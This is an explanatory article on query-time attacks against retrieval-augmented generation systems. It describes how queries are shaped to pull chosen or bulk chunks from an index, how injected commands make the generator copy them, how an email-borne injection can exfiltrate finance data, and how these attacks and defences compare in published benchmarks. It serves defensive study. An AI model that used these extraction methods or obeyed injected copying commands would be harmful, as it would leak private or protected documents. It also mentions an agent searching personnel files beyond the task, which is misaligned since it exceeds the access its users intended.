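# Query-time attacks on retrieval systems: targeted queries, bulk extraction and abuse of retrieval scope

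## How a retrieval system answers a query, and who can write the query

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents outside its training data. A RAG system stores the documents in a searchable index. For each question, it searches the index and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The term dates from 2020. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a 2026 review of the field, Tang, Li and colleagues call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge missing from its training data, such as a client's files or recent news.

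In a retrieval system, the words of the query determine which documents the model receives. Anyone who can write a query, or cause the system to write one, can therefore influence what the system retrieves from the index. A query-time attack exploits this influence through queries alone, without changing the index, the search software or the model. These attacks matter because many indexes hold text that some users are not allowed to read, or that no one is allowed to copy in full.

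### One question, from index to answer

A company that makes heat pumps, for example, might run an internal assistant whose index stores documents as 1,000 pieces, called chunks. Of these, 900 come from support manuals, 60 from personnel files and 40 from finance files. Each search returns the ten chunks that best match the query (top-k retrieval, with k = 10).

A thousand chunks keeps the arithmetic easy, but real indexes are much larger. Microsoft uses 10,000 chunks in a cost example for its Azure AI Search service. An OpenAI index created since November 2025 can hold up to 100 million files, according to *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an interface scheduled to shut down in August 2026. Ten results is a realistic setting. It is the default in OpenAI's search service, and developers can raise it to 50, according to the service's guide, *Retrieval*.

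Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks. The simplest method is a sliding window of fixed length, which is fast but can split a passage in the middle of an idea. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of a word), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks. An 8,000-token manual then becomes 19 chunks, and nearly every sentence appears in two of them. Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

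When a support worker asks why the pump stops after ten minutes, the same embedding model turns her question into a list of numbers. The retriever, the part that picks the chunks, compares this list with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two lists, treated as vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It is high when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. This measure can match texts that share no words. In OpenAI's sample, a question about when people went to the moon scores 65% against a sentence on the first lunar landing, though they share no words, and 28% against a sentence about eating a moon cake, though they share several. The worker can therefore expect a chunk about the compressor's thermal cut-out, even if the manual never uses the word "stop".

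Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, an early study of leaks from RAG systems, write this step as R(q, D) = {d₁, …, dₖ}, where the retriever R takes the query q and the document set D and returns the k members of D closest to q. With k = 10, the retriever returns ten chunks whether forty are relevant or none, unless the developer also sets a minimum score. The score measures similarity to the query, regardless of whether the user is allowed to see the chunk. Ten chunks drawn at random from the example index would include 0.6 personnel chunks on average, but a question about parental leave could return ten personnel chunks if no filter excludes them.

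Many systems add stages around this core. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, a test bench for leaks from RAG systems, trace a query through the fuller version:

1. A rewriter turns the question into several variants, to widen the search. OpenAI's optional rewriter also shortens: a polite request to know the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height".
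2. The retriever fetches candidate chunks for the variants. Many retrievers combine embeddings with keyword matching, which is safer for names, part numbers and code.
3. A reranker puts the candidates in a better order, and may drop some.
4. A summarizer condenses what remains.
5. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives the result together with the question as the user typed it.

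The generator's input is a single text that joins the developer's instructions, a formatted block of the retrieved passages and the user's question, as described in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026). With ten full chunks and no summarizer, the block of passages can reach 8,000 tokens. The support worker's question is about ten tokens long, and the answer on her screen may be two sentences long. She sees almost none of the retrieved text, though all of it was in the model's input.

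### An agent runs the loop several times

In the system described so far, the developer fixes the order of steps in advance. In agentic retrieval, as Tang and colleagues define it, the model decides whether to search, how to word the query, which source to use and when to stop. *Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on retrievers for such agents, describes the usual loop. In each turn, the model reasons about what information it still lacks and writes a query, and the system adds the retrieved passages to the model's working text. The model answers once it judges that it has enough information.

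Suppose a manager asks whether the company can afford to replace a batch of faulty pumps. The agent first searches the manuals for the fault and finds that a particular valve causes it. It then searches the finance files for the price of that valve and the repair budget. Finally, it searches the web for a supplier's current offer. The first two searches query the index and return up to 20 chunks, although the manager's question mentioned neither a valve nor a budget.

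Commercial products work along these lines. In Microsoft's version, a language model reads the whole conversation and breaks the request into smaller queries. The service runs them at the same time, reranks each set of results and merges the best. Its cost example assumes three queries per request and up to 50 reranked chunks per query, or up to 150 per request. Microsoft's listed sources include search indexes, cloud file storage, SharePoint (its document-sharing system) and the web. Tang and colleagues use a stricter definition of "agentic", which requires the model to change course because of what it has found. Splitting a question once at the start does not qualify, since a fixed pipeline can do that too.

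This also matters for security because passages retrieved in one turn become part of the text from which the model writes its next query. A sentence in a document can therefore influence where the agent searches next.

### Who writes the query

Most studies of query-time attacks assume the attacker has the access of an ordinary user, such as an employee, a customer on a public help page or someone with a stolen password. The attacker sees the answers and, in many products, links to the source files. They choose the wording of their questions and how many to send, up to a limit called the query budget. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can only send queries and read the final responses, for a limited number of rounds. He does not know how the system works inside and cannot see the value of k, the similarity scores or the raw chunks, though he can usually guess the subject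 of the database.

A third party with no account can still influence a query by writing a web page, email or shared document that a user's assistant later reads, or by building a link that opens the assistant with a question already filled in. They choose the wording but not when the assistant reads it, and often not whose assistant reads it. The search that follows runs with the user's permissions, which can make the assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program with broad permissions that is misled into using them for someone who lacks them. The third party does not see the answer, so to gain anything from the retrieved text they need an exit channel, which is any route by which that text can reach an outsider, such as a link, an image request or a shared file.

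In an agentic system, the model writes most of the queries itself. It works from the whole conversation, every passage retrieved so far and the list of available sources, which is more than either person sees. It chooses the wording, the sources and the number of searches, within the access rights that the developer or the user gave it. This can go wrong without an attacker. An agent working out the cost of a repair might open the personnel files because a technician's hourly pay looks relevant. Whether the manager learns of this depends on the product. Microsoft's service returns a log of the queries and the sources searched along with its results, but someone has to read the log to notice the problem.

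### Where query-time attacks end and other attacks begin

In a query-time attack, the attacker's only tool is the query, which they either type or cause the assistant to write. An agent that searches too widely with nobody steering it is not under attack, even if the company loses the same secret. Several better-known attacks on language models can have similar results but work by other means.

Poisoning attacks change the index by planting text for ordinary questions to retrieve. PoisonedRAG, the standard example, plants passages that rank high for a known question and push the answer towards the attacker's choice. In the heat-pump company's index, that could be a 1,001st chunk with a false pressure limit. Researchers have studied poisoning far more than any other attack in this area. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 attack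 papers by the point at which the attack first intervenes. In 42 papers the attack began in the store, before any search, while 16 were about extracting private knowledge and 5 about tampering with the retrieval step.

Embedding inversion reconstructs sensitive text from stolen embeddings. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) describe how an intruder can exploit weak authentication on the vector database to copy the embeddings without querying the assistant. They found no paper on protecting the original chunks that the database stores beside the vectors. An intruder who copies both doesn't need inversion to read the text.

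Training-data extraction recovers text the model memorised in training, so it would work with an empty index. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who planted made-up strings in a model's training data and then recovered them by querying the model. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested leaks of retrieved text and of training data separately. Their models readily output retrieved text, but adding retrieved text to the input made them less likely to reproduce memorised training data.

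Poisoning and query-time attacks overlap in one case. When an outsider's email arrives in a mailbox that the assistant searches, it changes the index by adding one message. If the email then makes the assistant run a search the attacker chose, that search counts as a query-time attack.

### Prompt injection, and the two parts of an attacking query

The generator receives instructions and documents in the same text. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which words typed into a web form run as database commands. Prompt injection is the language-model version, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in content or a link from someone else and often harms the user. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker needs, which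 is query access for direct injection and control over a resource that the model will read for indirect injection.

A query built to extract text from an index usually has two parts, a division that Zeng and colleagues introduced. The information part determines which passages the search retrieves, and the command part tells the generator to reproduce them. The command part is a direct prompt injection when a user types it. Suppose a support worker wants the company's salary records. Her information part would resemble a salary record, so that personnel chunks fill the ten places. Without a command part, the generator would probably write a short answer from those chunks, or decline. With only a command part, it might copy its passages faithfully, but they would be whichever ten the search retrieved.

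An early experiment shows that a query can retrieve text without making the model reproduce it. Zeng and colleagues sent 250 queries to a system that held the emails of the energy company Enron, retrieved two results per query and used GPT-3.5-turbo as the generator. The information part of each query was a random snippet of web text. Together, the queries retrieved 452 different emails out of a possible 500, but only 116 queries made the model copy 20 or more tokens word for word. The model is long out of date, but Zhang and colleagues still score retrieval and reproduction separately in 2026.

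An attacker who sends many queries usually keeps the command part fixed and varies the information part. Qi and colleagues define his aim as maximizing φ(A, D*) − λ·φ(A, D∖D*), where D* is the set of chunks he wants, A is all the answers he has collected, and D∖D* is the rest of the index. The function φ measures how much of a set the answers reproduce, and λ is the weight he gives to avoiding unwanted text. If he is after personnel data, D* is the 60 personnel chunks. If he wants everything, D* is all 1,000 chunks and the second term drops out.

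The information part of the query is meant to steer the retriever, and the command part is meant to steer the generator. In the simplest systems one embedding covers the whole query, so a long command dilutes the information part. Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues found that their longest command retrieved fewer distinct documents. A rewriter can strip the command from the search query, but in the pipeline that Zhang and colleagues describe, the command would still reach the generator, which gets the question as the user typed it.

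Some attacks need no command part. If nothing checks who is asking, an assistant that answers questions about salaries will disclose them to anyone. One extraction method that Xu and colleagues list collects an index's knowledge without openly trying to override the model's instructions.

### Three kinds of harm

The simplest harm is that a user reads a document they aren't allowed to see. For example, a support worker with no right to see personnel files asks about a colleague's pay and gets an answer. This takes only one query, and a single chunk may contain everything she wanted. The system failed when it included that chunk in her search results, which a permission check on the search would have prevented.

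Copying a collection is different because each answer may be legitimate. A customer on the company's help page may read any passage from the manuals that bears on his problem, but he may not take all 900 manual chunks to set up a rival support service. Permission checks on single chunks won't catch him, since he is entitled to each one. The relevant measure is coverage, the share of the index that his queries have returned at least once. At ten chunks a query, he could in principle reach all 900 in 90 queries. Xu and colleagues' definition of protected knowledge fits this case, since it covers content that may support an answer but must not be disclosed beyond what the owner's policy allows. The manuals are worth stealing because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a good knowledge base is expensive to build and cheap to query.

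The last harm is sending an outsider a document that the victim is allowed to read. Suppose the company's finance officer can read all 40 finance chunks. An outsider emails her a message with hidden instructions. When she asks her assistant to summarise the day's mail, it also searches the finance files and puts a figure from them in the address of a link or an image. NIST describes similar demonstrations by researchers, in which a model sends a user's data to an address that the attacker controls. The permission check on the search correctly passes, because the officer could have opened the file herself. The query budget doesn't prevent the attack either, because it takes only one search. The attack requires the assistant to run a search that the officer didn't ask for, and a channel that can carry the result to the outsider.

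## Shaping a query to bring up chosen chunks

The wording of a query determines its embedding, so whoever writes the query controls which chunks are nearest to it. An attacker can therefore exploit similarity search without changing how it works, and only has to find wording whose embedding is close to the chunks they want.

### How a change of wording changes the result

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the heat-pump company's index held only three chunks: A, a salary record, at (1, 0); B, a handbook page on overtime, at (0.6, 0.8); and C, a page from a pump manual, at (0, 1). Every vector in the example has length 1, so the cosine similarity of a query and a chunk is their dot product.

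An employee's question about overtime has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its score against B is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the highest of the three, so with k = 1 the retriever returns the handbook page. If she rewords the question to read more like a payroll entry, its embedding might move to (0.96, 0.28), which would rank the salary record first.

| Query | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Returned |
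|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.6 | B |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.28 | A |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −0.8 | −1 | A |

The query in the last row resembles none of the chunks. The retriever still returns chunk A, with a score of zero, because it always returns one chunk.

In this picture, A lies at 0 degrees, B at about 53 and C at 90. A query between 0 and 90 degrees returns A if it falls below about 27 degrees, C if it falls above about 72, and B otherwise. Someone who knew these positions could read the whole index with three queries, while someone who didn't might send ten differently worded questions and get the handbook page every time.

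### A known subject, or anything new

An attacker uses a targeted query to find chunks on a subject he has chosen, such as salaries. He needs some idea of what those chunks look like, and he fails if all ten retrieved chunks are handbook pages on pay policy instead of salary records.

An attacker using untargeted queries tries to retrieve any chunk he has not yet seen. He can start without knowing what the index holds, but he gains nothing when a query returns a chunk he already has, so his queries have to spread across the index.

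The aims of targeted retrieval and bulk extraction can conflict. A query close to one salary record tends to retrieve that record's neighbours, which helps a targeted attacker but wastes queries for an attacker extracting in bulk.

### Three ways to write the information part

The simplest method is to send random text. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, built a medical chatbot on 1,000 real conversations between patients and doctors and sent it 800 queries, each with 20 random tokens as its information part. With k = 20, the retriever returned 16,000 results in total, yet the queries extracted less than 20% of the 1,000 documents, so the same few must have come back repeatedly. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because strings of random tokens don't resemble natural language. Their embeddings therefore lie away from all the documents, and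 the same chunks tend to be nearest each time. The last row of the table shows a small example of this.

Random snippets of real writing can do much better. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, snippets of web text reached 83 to 87% of the chunks they could possibly have reached in an index of Enron emails, but only 34 to 38% in a collection of scientific abstracts. Qi and colleagues got poor results with random sentences written by a language model. They attributed this to using the same prompt throughout, which made the sentences too similar.

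A second family of methods optimises the query in embedding space. Cohen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which embedding model the system uses and can run it. The attacker picks a target position in that space and searches by trial and error for a string of tokens whose embedding lies close to it. Each query begins with a fixed command, and the search changes only the ending until the embedding of the whole text is close to the target. This prevents a long command from diluting the part of the query meant to steer retrieval. The resulting text is usually gibberish.

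The choice of targets made most of the difference. When Cohen and colleagues drew targets at random from a statistical model of English embeddings, they again extracted less than 20% of the documents. Their adaptive version, which calculates the average position of the documents collected so far and aims far from it, extracted 80.6%. The result depended on k, with 43.4% at k = 5 and 64.5% at k = 10, and ranged from 80.4% to 98.8% across five embedding models. These shares are high, but the index was small and the attack was allowed many retrievals. It collected 806 documents from 16,000 returned results, or about one new document for every 20.

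The remaining attacks use a language model to write natural questions. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a targeted example. If the attacker knows the subject, he puts likely keywords, such as the names of diseases, into an open question. If he doesn't, a model writes ten broad questions on different subjects. He sends each one to the RAG system and to an ordinary language model, and compares the answers sentence by sentence. A sentence with no counterpart in the ordinary model's answer probably came from the index, so he uses its vocabulary to write a more specific question. He doesn't need to know anything about the embedding model. Chen and colleagues report a privacy extraction rate above 91% for indexes on one subject and 83% for indexes that mix several.

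### Six attacks under the same conditions

Studies of these methods used different documents, values of k and definitions of success, so their percentages can't be compared. Qi and colleagues built their benchmark, presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, to run the methods side by side. It uses four collections: about 112,000 medical questions and answers, 517,000 Enron emails, 26,000 Harry Potter entries and 1,300 encyclopedia entries on Pokémon. They tested these with three embedding models and with generators from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families.

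Three of the six attacks are random, using random tokens, random sentences from a language model, or tokens optimised towards targets sampled from Wikipedia text. The other three, Cohen and colleagues' adaptive method, CopyBreak and the implicit extraction attack (IKEA), adapt to what they have already collected. CopyBreak alternates between exploring new subjects and having a model write text that might come just before or after a passage it has already collected. IKEA sends ordinary-looking questions about topics in the index and favours the topics that have worked.

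The benchmark scores retrieval and reproduction separately. Retrieval effectiveness is the number of different wanted chunks retrieved, divided by the total number of chunks returned. If 200 queries return ten chunks each, and 500 of the 2,000 are different wanted chunks, the score is 25. The score measures how little an attack repeats itself, not how much of the index the attacker has seen. Cohen and colleagues' 80.6% would be around 5 on this scale, because the 16,000 places in the results could hold at most 1,000 different documents.

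Generation effectiveness measures how closely the answer matches the retrieved text, with one score for shared wording and another for similar meaning. A combined score counts the wanted chunks that the system both retrieved and reproduced. The attack success rate is the share of queries that retrieved at least one wanted chunk and got an answer that another language model judged informative.

These retrieval scores are averaged over the four collections. The last column shows the effect of also requiring each new query to differ from all earlier ones.

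| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold | No defence, varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 | 25.1 |
| Random sentences | 11.7 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Optimised, Wikipedia targets | 56.9 | 28.7 | 71.8 |
| Optimised, adaptive targets | 60.9 | 24.0 | 67.2 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 | 35.5 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 | 27.7 |

Without a defence, the two optimised attacks do far better than those that use natural questions. Natural questions are more repetitive because two different topics can lead to much the same question, and CopyBreak's continuations overlap with passages it already has.

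The last column shows a weakness in the adaptive method. It steers away from the chunks collected so far but ignores its own earlier queries, so it can send near-identical queries that all lie far from those chunks. With the extra rule, plain sampling from Wikipedia-like text overtakes it, so steering away from collected chunks seems to matter less than spreading queries evenly over ordinary English.

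The resources these attacks need are not a great obstacle. The optimised attacks need no language model to write their queries, though the token search takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attack that writes continuations used about a million tokens for 200 queries, and IKEA used about a quarter as many.

### What a similarity threshold stops

A similarity threshold adds a minimum score to top-k retrieval. In the small example, with a threshold of 0.3, the query at (0, −1) would return nothing, while the overtime question would still return the handbook page.

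This works well against optimised queries. The adaptive attack fell from 60.9 to 24.0, and the Wikipedia version from 56.9 to 28.7. Both attacks target positions that need not correspond to any chunk, so even the best match scores low. On the medical collection, most of the chunks they retrieved scored around 0.2. Scores for CopyBreak and IKEA centred on about 0.4, because these attacks use natural-language queries about subjects in the index. A threshold between the two values removes most of what the optimised attacks retrieve but lets the natural-language queries through.

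IKEA's score even rose with the threshold, from 24.5 to 31.3, though the attacker may not have seen more of the index. The score's denominator is the number of chunks returned, so a filter that removes mostly repeats can raise it. IKEA also chooses its topics based on earlier answers, and withholding weak matches may help it identify sooner which topics are worth pursuing.

Qi and colleagues then varied the threshold:

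- From −1 (no filter) to 0, nothing changed, since nearly all scores were above zero.
- At 0.3, the three random attacks and the adaptive one dropped markedly, and CopyBreak and IKEA much less.
- At 0.5 and 0.7, retrieval effectiveness came close to zero for nearly every attack, but the recall of useful chunks fell steeply between 0.3 and 0.7.

The strict settings therefore block much of the legitimate use along with the attacker's natural questions. An honest user's question is also natural language about something in the index, and if it scores no higher than the attacker's, no cut-off can admit the honest question and refuse the attacker's.

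Cohen and colleagues came to a similar view without testing it. They rate thresholds as a mitigation that attackers can get round by writing queries with high similarity scores. A low threshold is still worth having because it makes the gibberish queries much less productive and keeps the system from returning chunks when the index has nothing relevant. The right threshold depends on the embedding model and the documents, so an operator has to find it by measuring recall on real questions.

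### Defences before and after the search

The benchmark's other three defences do not change the ranking. A query block uses a language model to screen queries before the search runs and reject those that look like extraction attempts. It stopped most of the attacks but not IKEA. Five of the six attacks carried the same explicit command to reproduce the text, so this test mainly measured how well the model recognises such a command. IKEA's questions contain no command, so the model had little reason to reject them.

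A system block is a standing instruction that tells the generator not to reveal raw or private text from the documents. It lowered both the reproduction scores and the attack success rate for most attacks, with IKEA again the exception.

A summary defence prompts the generator to summarise the retrieved text, including only what the question requires. It reduced reproduction for all six attacks, and a query with no real connection to the retrieved chunks often produced an empty summary. In a separate test on Vietnamese medical questions, the word-overlap score for random tokens dropped from 100 to about 4, but on a Chinese collection it dropped only from 61 to 36. The defence hardly changed retrieval in either test. The adaptive attack, for example, scored 51.0 on the Chinese collection without the defence and 51.8 with it, so the same kind of material still reached the model.

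Qi and colleagues also tried SAGE, a method that replaces the whole collection with a paraphrased version before indexing, so that the original wording is no longer there to copy. It beat the system block and the summary defence, with an average semantic similarity of 53.1 between answers and retrieved text. They could test it only on the two smallest collections. Rewriting the Enron emails would take about 22.6 billion tokens and more than ten days, and cost roughly $6,100. A cheaper method, which obscures only the sensitive details at answer time, gave only moderate protection because it leaves the surrounding text intact.

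None of these defences stopped every attack. The query block and the threshold at moderate settings both let IKEA through because its questions contain no suspicious command and match the documents well.

### Chunks, whole records and triplets

How a system stores its documents also changes what a query can bring up. Qi and colleagues compared whole records (one email, or one patient's question), fixed-length chunks with 20% overlap, and graph triplets. A triplet is a fact in the form entity, relation, entity, such as "employee 114 – earns – 41,000".

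Because the three differ so much in size, the comparison counts pieces of private information retrieved per token of retrieved text. Fixed-length chunks gave the attacker the least, because they cut records apart and their overlap returns the same sentences twice. Triplets gave by far the most, because the extraction step has already removed the filler around each fact.

This result is measured per token, but most attackers are limited in how many queries they can make, and ten chunks of 800 tokens may well hold more private facts than ten triplets. The finding matters most where answers are short or the operator limits their length, because a single line can carry a complete fact. It does not justify relying on chunking as a defence, since an attacker who wants one salary needs only the chunk that contains it.

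### When the attacker has the wrong embedding model

The optimised attack has a stronger requirement than the others, since the attacker must know the system's embedding model. Different models place the same text in different positions. Qi and colleagues tested what happens when he guesses wrong, using a small, a medium and a large model (MiniLM, GTE-base and BGE-large) on the Enron emails. The scores for the adaptive optimised attack were:

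| Model in the retriever | Attacker uses MiniLM | Attacker uses GTE-base | Attacker uses BGE-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 90.5 | 40.3 | 43.5 |
| GTE-base | 35.7 | 69.3 | 38.7 |
| BGE-large | 25.5 | 33.3 | 62.2 |

The average is 74 when the models match and about 36 when they differ. A string of tokens that lands far from the collected chunks in one model's space may land close to them in another's, because its position depends on quirks of the first model. Natural questions don't have this problem, because any good embedding model will place a question about valves near a passage about valves. Qi and colleagues' scores for IKEA average 35 with matching models and 33 with different ones.

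Without the right embedding model, the optimised attack therefore does about as well as IKEA. Keeping the model's name secret weakens that attack but does not protect against IKEA's natural questions. Many systems also use well-known public models, so an attacker has only a short list to try.

### Why a second benchmark puts the optimised attack last

Zhang and colleagues got very different results for the same attack in their LeakDojo tests. They sent 200 queries per attack to four collections and counted the different chunks retrieved as a share of the maximum possible, which is nearly the same measure as retrieval effectiveness. The adaptive optimised attack scored lowest on every collection: about 5 to 7% on scientific abstracts and financial questions, 11 to 12% on medical texts and 14 to 17% on the Enron emails. Every other attack scored at least 47% on the emails.

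A mismatch between the attacker's embedding model and the retriever's is the obvious possible explanation, but it would account for only part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues used BGE-large in the retriever but do not state which model the attacker used to optimise his queries, so a mismatch is unconfirmed. With BGE-large in the retriever and a different model on the attacker's side, Qi and colleagues still measured 25.5 and 33.3 on the Enron emails, well below 62.2 but also well above 14 to 17.

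Something else in the set-up probably contributed, most likely the similarity threshold. Zhang and colleagues' retriever required a minimum similarity of 0.75, and a threshold hurts this attack more than any other. With most generators, more than 80% of the optimised queries still led the model to copy out at least one chunk, but the threshold may have cut each query's results to one or two chunks. That would lower the attack's score without making the queries fail. Their retriever also selected results for variety as well as relevance, which the team found to reduce leakage somewhat.

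The rewriter and reranker do not appear to have weakened the attack. On the medical texts, it reached about 9 to 12% with the retriever alone and 12 to 15% with both stages added.

The two benchmarks also give conflicting results for a threshold of this size. In Qi and colleagues' tests, hardly any attack survived at 0.7, yet several of Zhang and colleagues' attacks reached more than 80% of the possible chunks on the emails with a nominal threshold of 0.75. Either the two systems score similarity on different scales or the threshold worked differently in each. A direct test would run the optimised attack against Zhang and colleagues' retriever, with both the attacker and the retriever using BGE-large, once with the threshold and once without it. Until then, the high scores for this attack are best read as results for an attacker who knows the embedding model and faces no threshold.

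## Getting the retrieved text into the answer

Retrieved text leaks only when the generator copies it or restates its contents in the answer. A support worker may write a query that sends ten personnel chunks to the generator, but she sees only the answer. If the generator replies that it can't help, she learns nothing about her colleagues' pay. An attacker can command the generator to copy the retrieved text, or ask an ordinary question that the generator answers using that text. Most of the early research dealt with copying, which is also easier to measure.

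### Copying from custom GPTs

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the KDD benchmark, ran the best-known early test on a commercial product in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*. They picked 25 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build and can supply with their own files, in fields such as law, finance and medicine. A plain command to copy the context got refusals or empty answers. A reworded command worked on all 25, taking one query on 17 of them and two on the other eight. Each query extracted about 750 words on average.

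The team then tried to copy whole collections with 100 queries each. They recovered 41.73% of the first Harry Potter book, or about 32,000 of its 77,000 words, from a GPT that held the novels. They recovered 3.22%, or about 50,000 words, from a GPT they had built on 1,165 new Wikipedia articles totaling 1,569,000 words.

The book was also easier to extract because the queries covered it chapter by chapter, which takes some knowledge of the contents, and because the model had quite possibly been trained on it. In a separate test with Llama 2 models, word overlap between the answers and the retrieved text was about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale for Harry Potter than for Wikipedia text written after the models were trained. The Wikipedia figure is therefore the better guide to how much 100 queries would have extracted from private files, at least for GPTs as they were in March 2024.

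Tests on open models suggest that generators comply because they are trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to do what users ask, raised the overlap between answer and retrieved text by an average of 66 points across four models. With Llama 3 8B, a standing instruction not to repeat the context lowered the share of the original text that the attacker could rebuild only from 88.9% to 87.6%. Changing how the model reads its input, so that the retrieved documents and the user's query have equal weight whatever their order, lowered the share to 58.0%. Combining the two measures lowered it to 52.3%.

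### Six attacks on fourteen models

The GPT experiment changed the retrieval and the command together, so it can't show which of them limits an attack. Zhang and colleagues designed LeakDojo, released in May 2026, to vary them separately. They ran six attacks with 200 queries each:

- the early attack by Zeng and colleagues, with random web snippets;
- a version of the copying attack by Zhenting Qi's team, with newly generated questions;
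- the adaptive optimised attack by Cohen and colleagues;
- RAG-Thief, which writes continuations of passages it has already collected;
- Pirates of the RAG, which explores an index through keywords;
- IKEA, which normally asks ordinary questions but here carried an added copying command.

The four indexes held 3,633 medical texts, 5,183 scientific abstracts, 57,638 financial texts and 577,401 Enron emails. Six of the fourteen generators were tested against all six attacks on all four indexes. The other eight were tested against all six attacks only on the medical texts, though some were also included in smaller tests on other indexes. Most published figures are averages over three versions of the system: the retriever alone, the retriever with a reranker, and the retriever with both a reranker and a rewriter.

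The retrieval rate, as before, is the number of different chunks retrieved divided by the maximum possible (k × N, for N queries). The compliance rate is the share of queries whose answer reproduces more than half of at least one chunk, counting words that appear in the same order. Leakage is the number of different chunks reproduced in this way, also divided by k × N.

None of these metrics measures coverage, the share of the index that the attacker retrieved, because none includes the size of the index. The highest leakage in the study was 88.3%, for Pirates of the RAG on the Enron emails with Gemini-3-flash as generator. Yet even at ten chunks a query, 200 queries can return at most 2,000 of the 577,401 emails, or about 0.3% of the index.

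### Leakage as a product

Zhang and colleagues found that leakage is close to the retrieval rate multiplied by the compliance rate. Suppose 200 queries could return 1,000 different chunks but return only 800, and the model follows half the commands. If it copies everything when it follows a command, and whether it follows one doesn't depend on which chunks came back, about 400 chunks leak. That is 40% of the possible 1,000, or 80% retrieval times 50% compliance.

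The first of those conditions holds fairly well, since models tend to copy a chunk whole or refuse altogether. With o4-mini and Pirates of the RAG on the scientific abstracts, leakage was 52.1% when copying 30% of a chunk was enough to count and 52.0% when the bar was 90%. The rule can be checked against single results:

| Attack, generator and index | Retrieval rate | Compliance rate | Product | Observed leakage |
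|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates of the RAG, Gemini-3-flash, emails | 88.4 | 100 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Pirates of the RAG, Qwen-3-235B, emails | 81.2 | 58.5 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| Pirates of the RAG, DeepSeek-V3, emails | 75.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Adaptive optimised, GPT-5.1, medical texts | 11.8 | 97.5 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| RAG-Thief, Gemini-3-flash, abstracts | 32.3 | 41.0 | 13.2 | 19.1 |
| IKEA with copying command, DeepSeek-V3, financial texts | 61.1 | 71.8 | 43.9 | 22.9 |

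The product is far off in the last two rows, too high for IKEA and too low for RAG-Thief. A query counts as compliant if the answer contains even one chunk, so the product is too high when the model copies one or two chunks and leaves out the rest. That probably explains the IKEA row. The product is too low when successful queries retrieve more new chunks than refused ones do. RAG-Thief fits this pattern because it builds each query from text it has already collected, and a refusal gives it nothing new to use.

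A further test paired every attack's queries with every attack's command, using Qwen-3-8B as the generator and the abstracts as the index. The Pirates of the RAG queries leaked 56.3% with their own command and 63.2% with RAG-Thief's. The adaptive optimised queries leaked at most 7.4% with any command, because they retrieved little. Most of the 36 pairs fit the product closely.

The two factors are not fully independent, though. The generated questions retrieved between 18.5% and 48.1% of the possible chunks, depending on the command embedded with them. The rule is still useful to an operator because it implies that halving both rates would cut leakage to about a quarter.

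### Which models comply

On a given index, an attack's retrieval rate usually changed little between generators, but compliance ranged from almost zero to 100%. The table shows compliance rates on the emails and each model's score on IFEval, a standard test of how well models follow instructions.

| Generator | IFEval score | Zeng and colleagues' attack | RAG-Thief | Pirates of the RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
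| Gemini-3-flash | 92.5 | 88.5 | 61.0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 91.5 | 31.7 | 46.7 | 88.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 86.5 | 14.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 4.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 85.2 | 0.5 | 98.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.2 | 0.2 | 97.3 | 12.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that models with higher IFEval scores complied more often (r = 0.578, p = 0.039). That correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between models, and the p-value implies only about 13 data points. In the table, a model's average is also a poor guide to how it responds to any one command. DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest score of the six and almost never obeyed the command from Zeng and colleagues' attack, yet it obeyed RAG-Thief's 97% of the time. GPT-5.1 did the reverse. An operator who tests only one command and sees a refusal could therefore wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

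The newest generators in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash, are older than today's strongest models, whose leakage rates may differ. A model that follows instructions better might leak more because it obeys the user's copying command more readily, or leak less because it follows a developer's rule against revealing documents more reliably. The main LeakDojo tests included no defence, so they provide evidence only about the first possibility. They also ran each generator at temperature zero, which removes randomness from its choice of words. In a side test, temperature zero gave the highest leakage of five settings, 56.5% against 39 to 50% at the others.

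### Faithful answers and secret documents

Developers want a generator to stick to the retrieved text, a quality they call faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to score the faithfulness of six generators and found that the more faithful configurations also leaked more.

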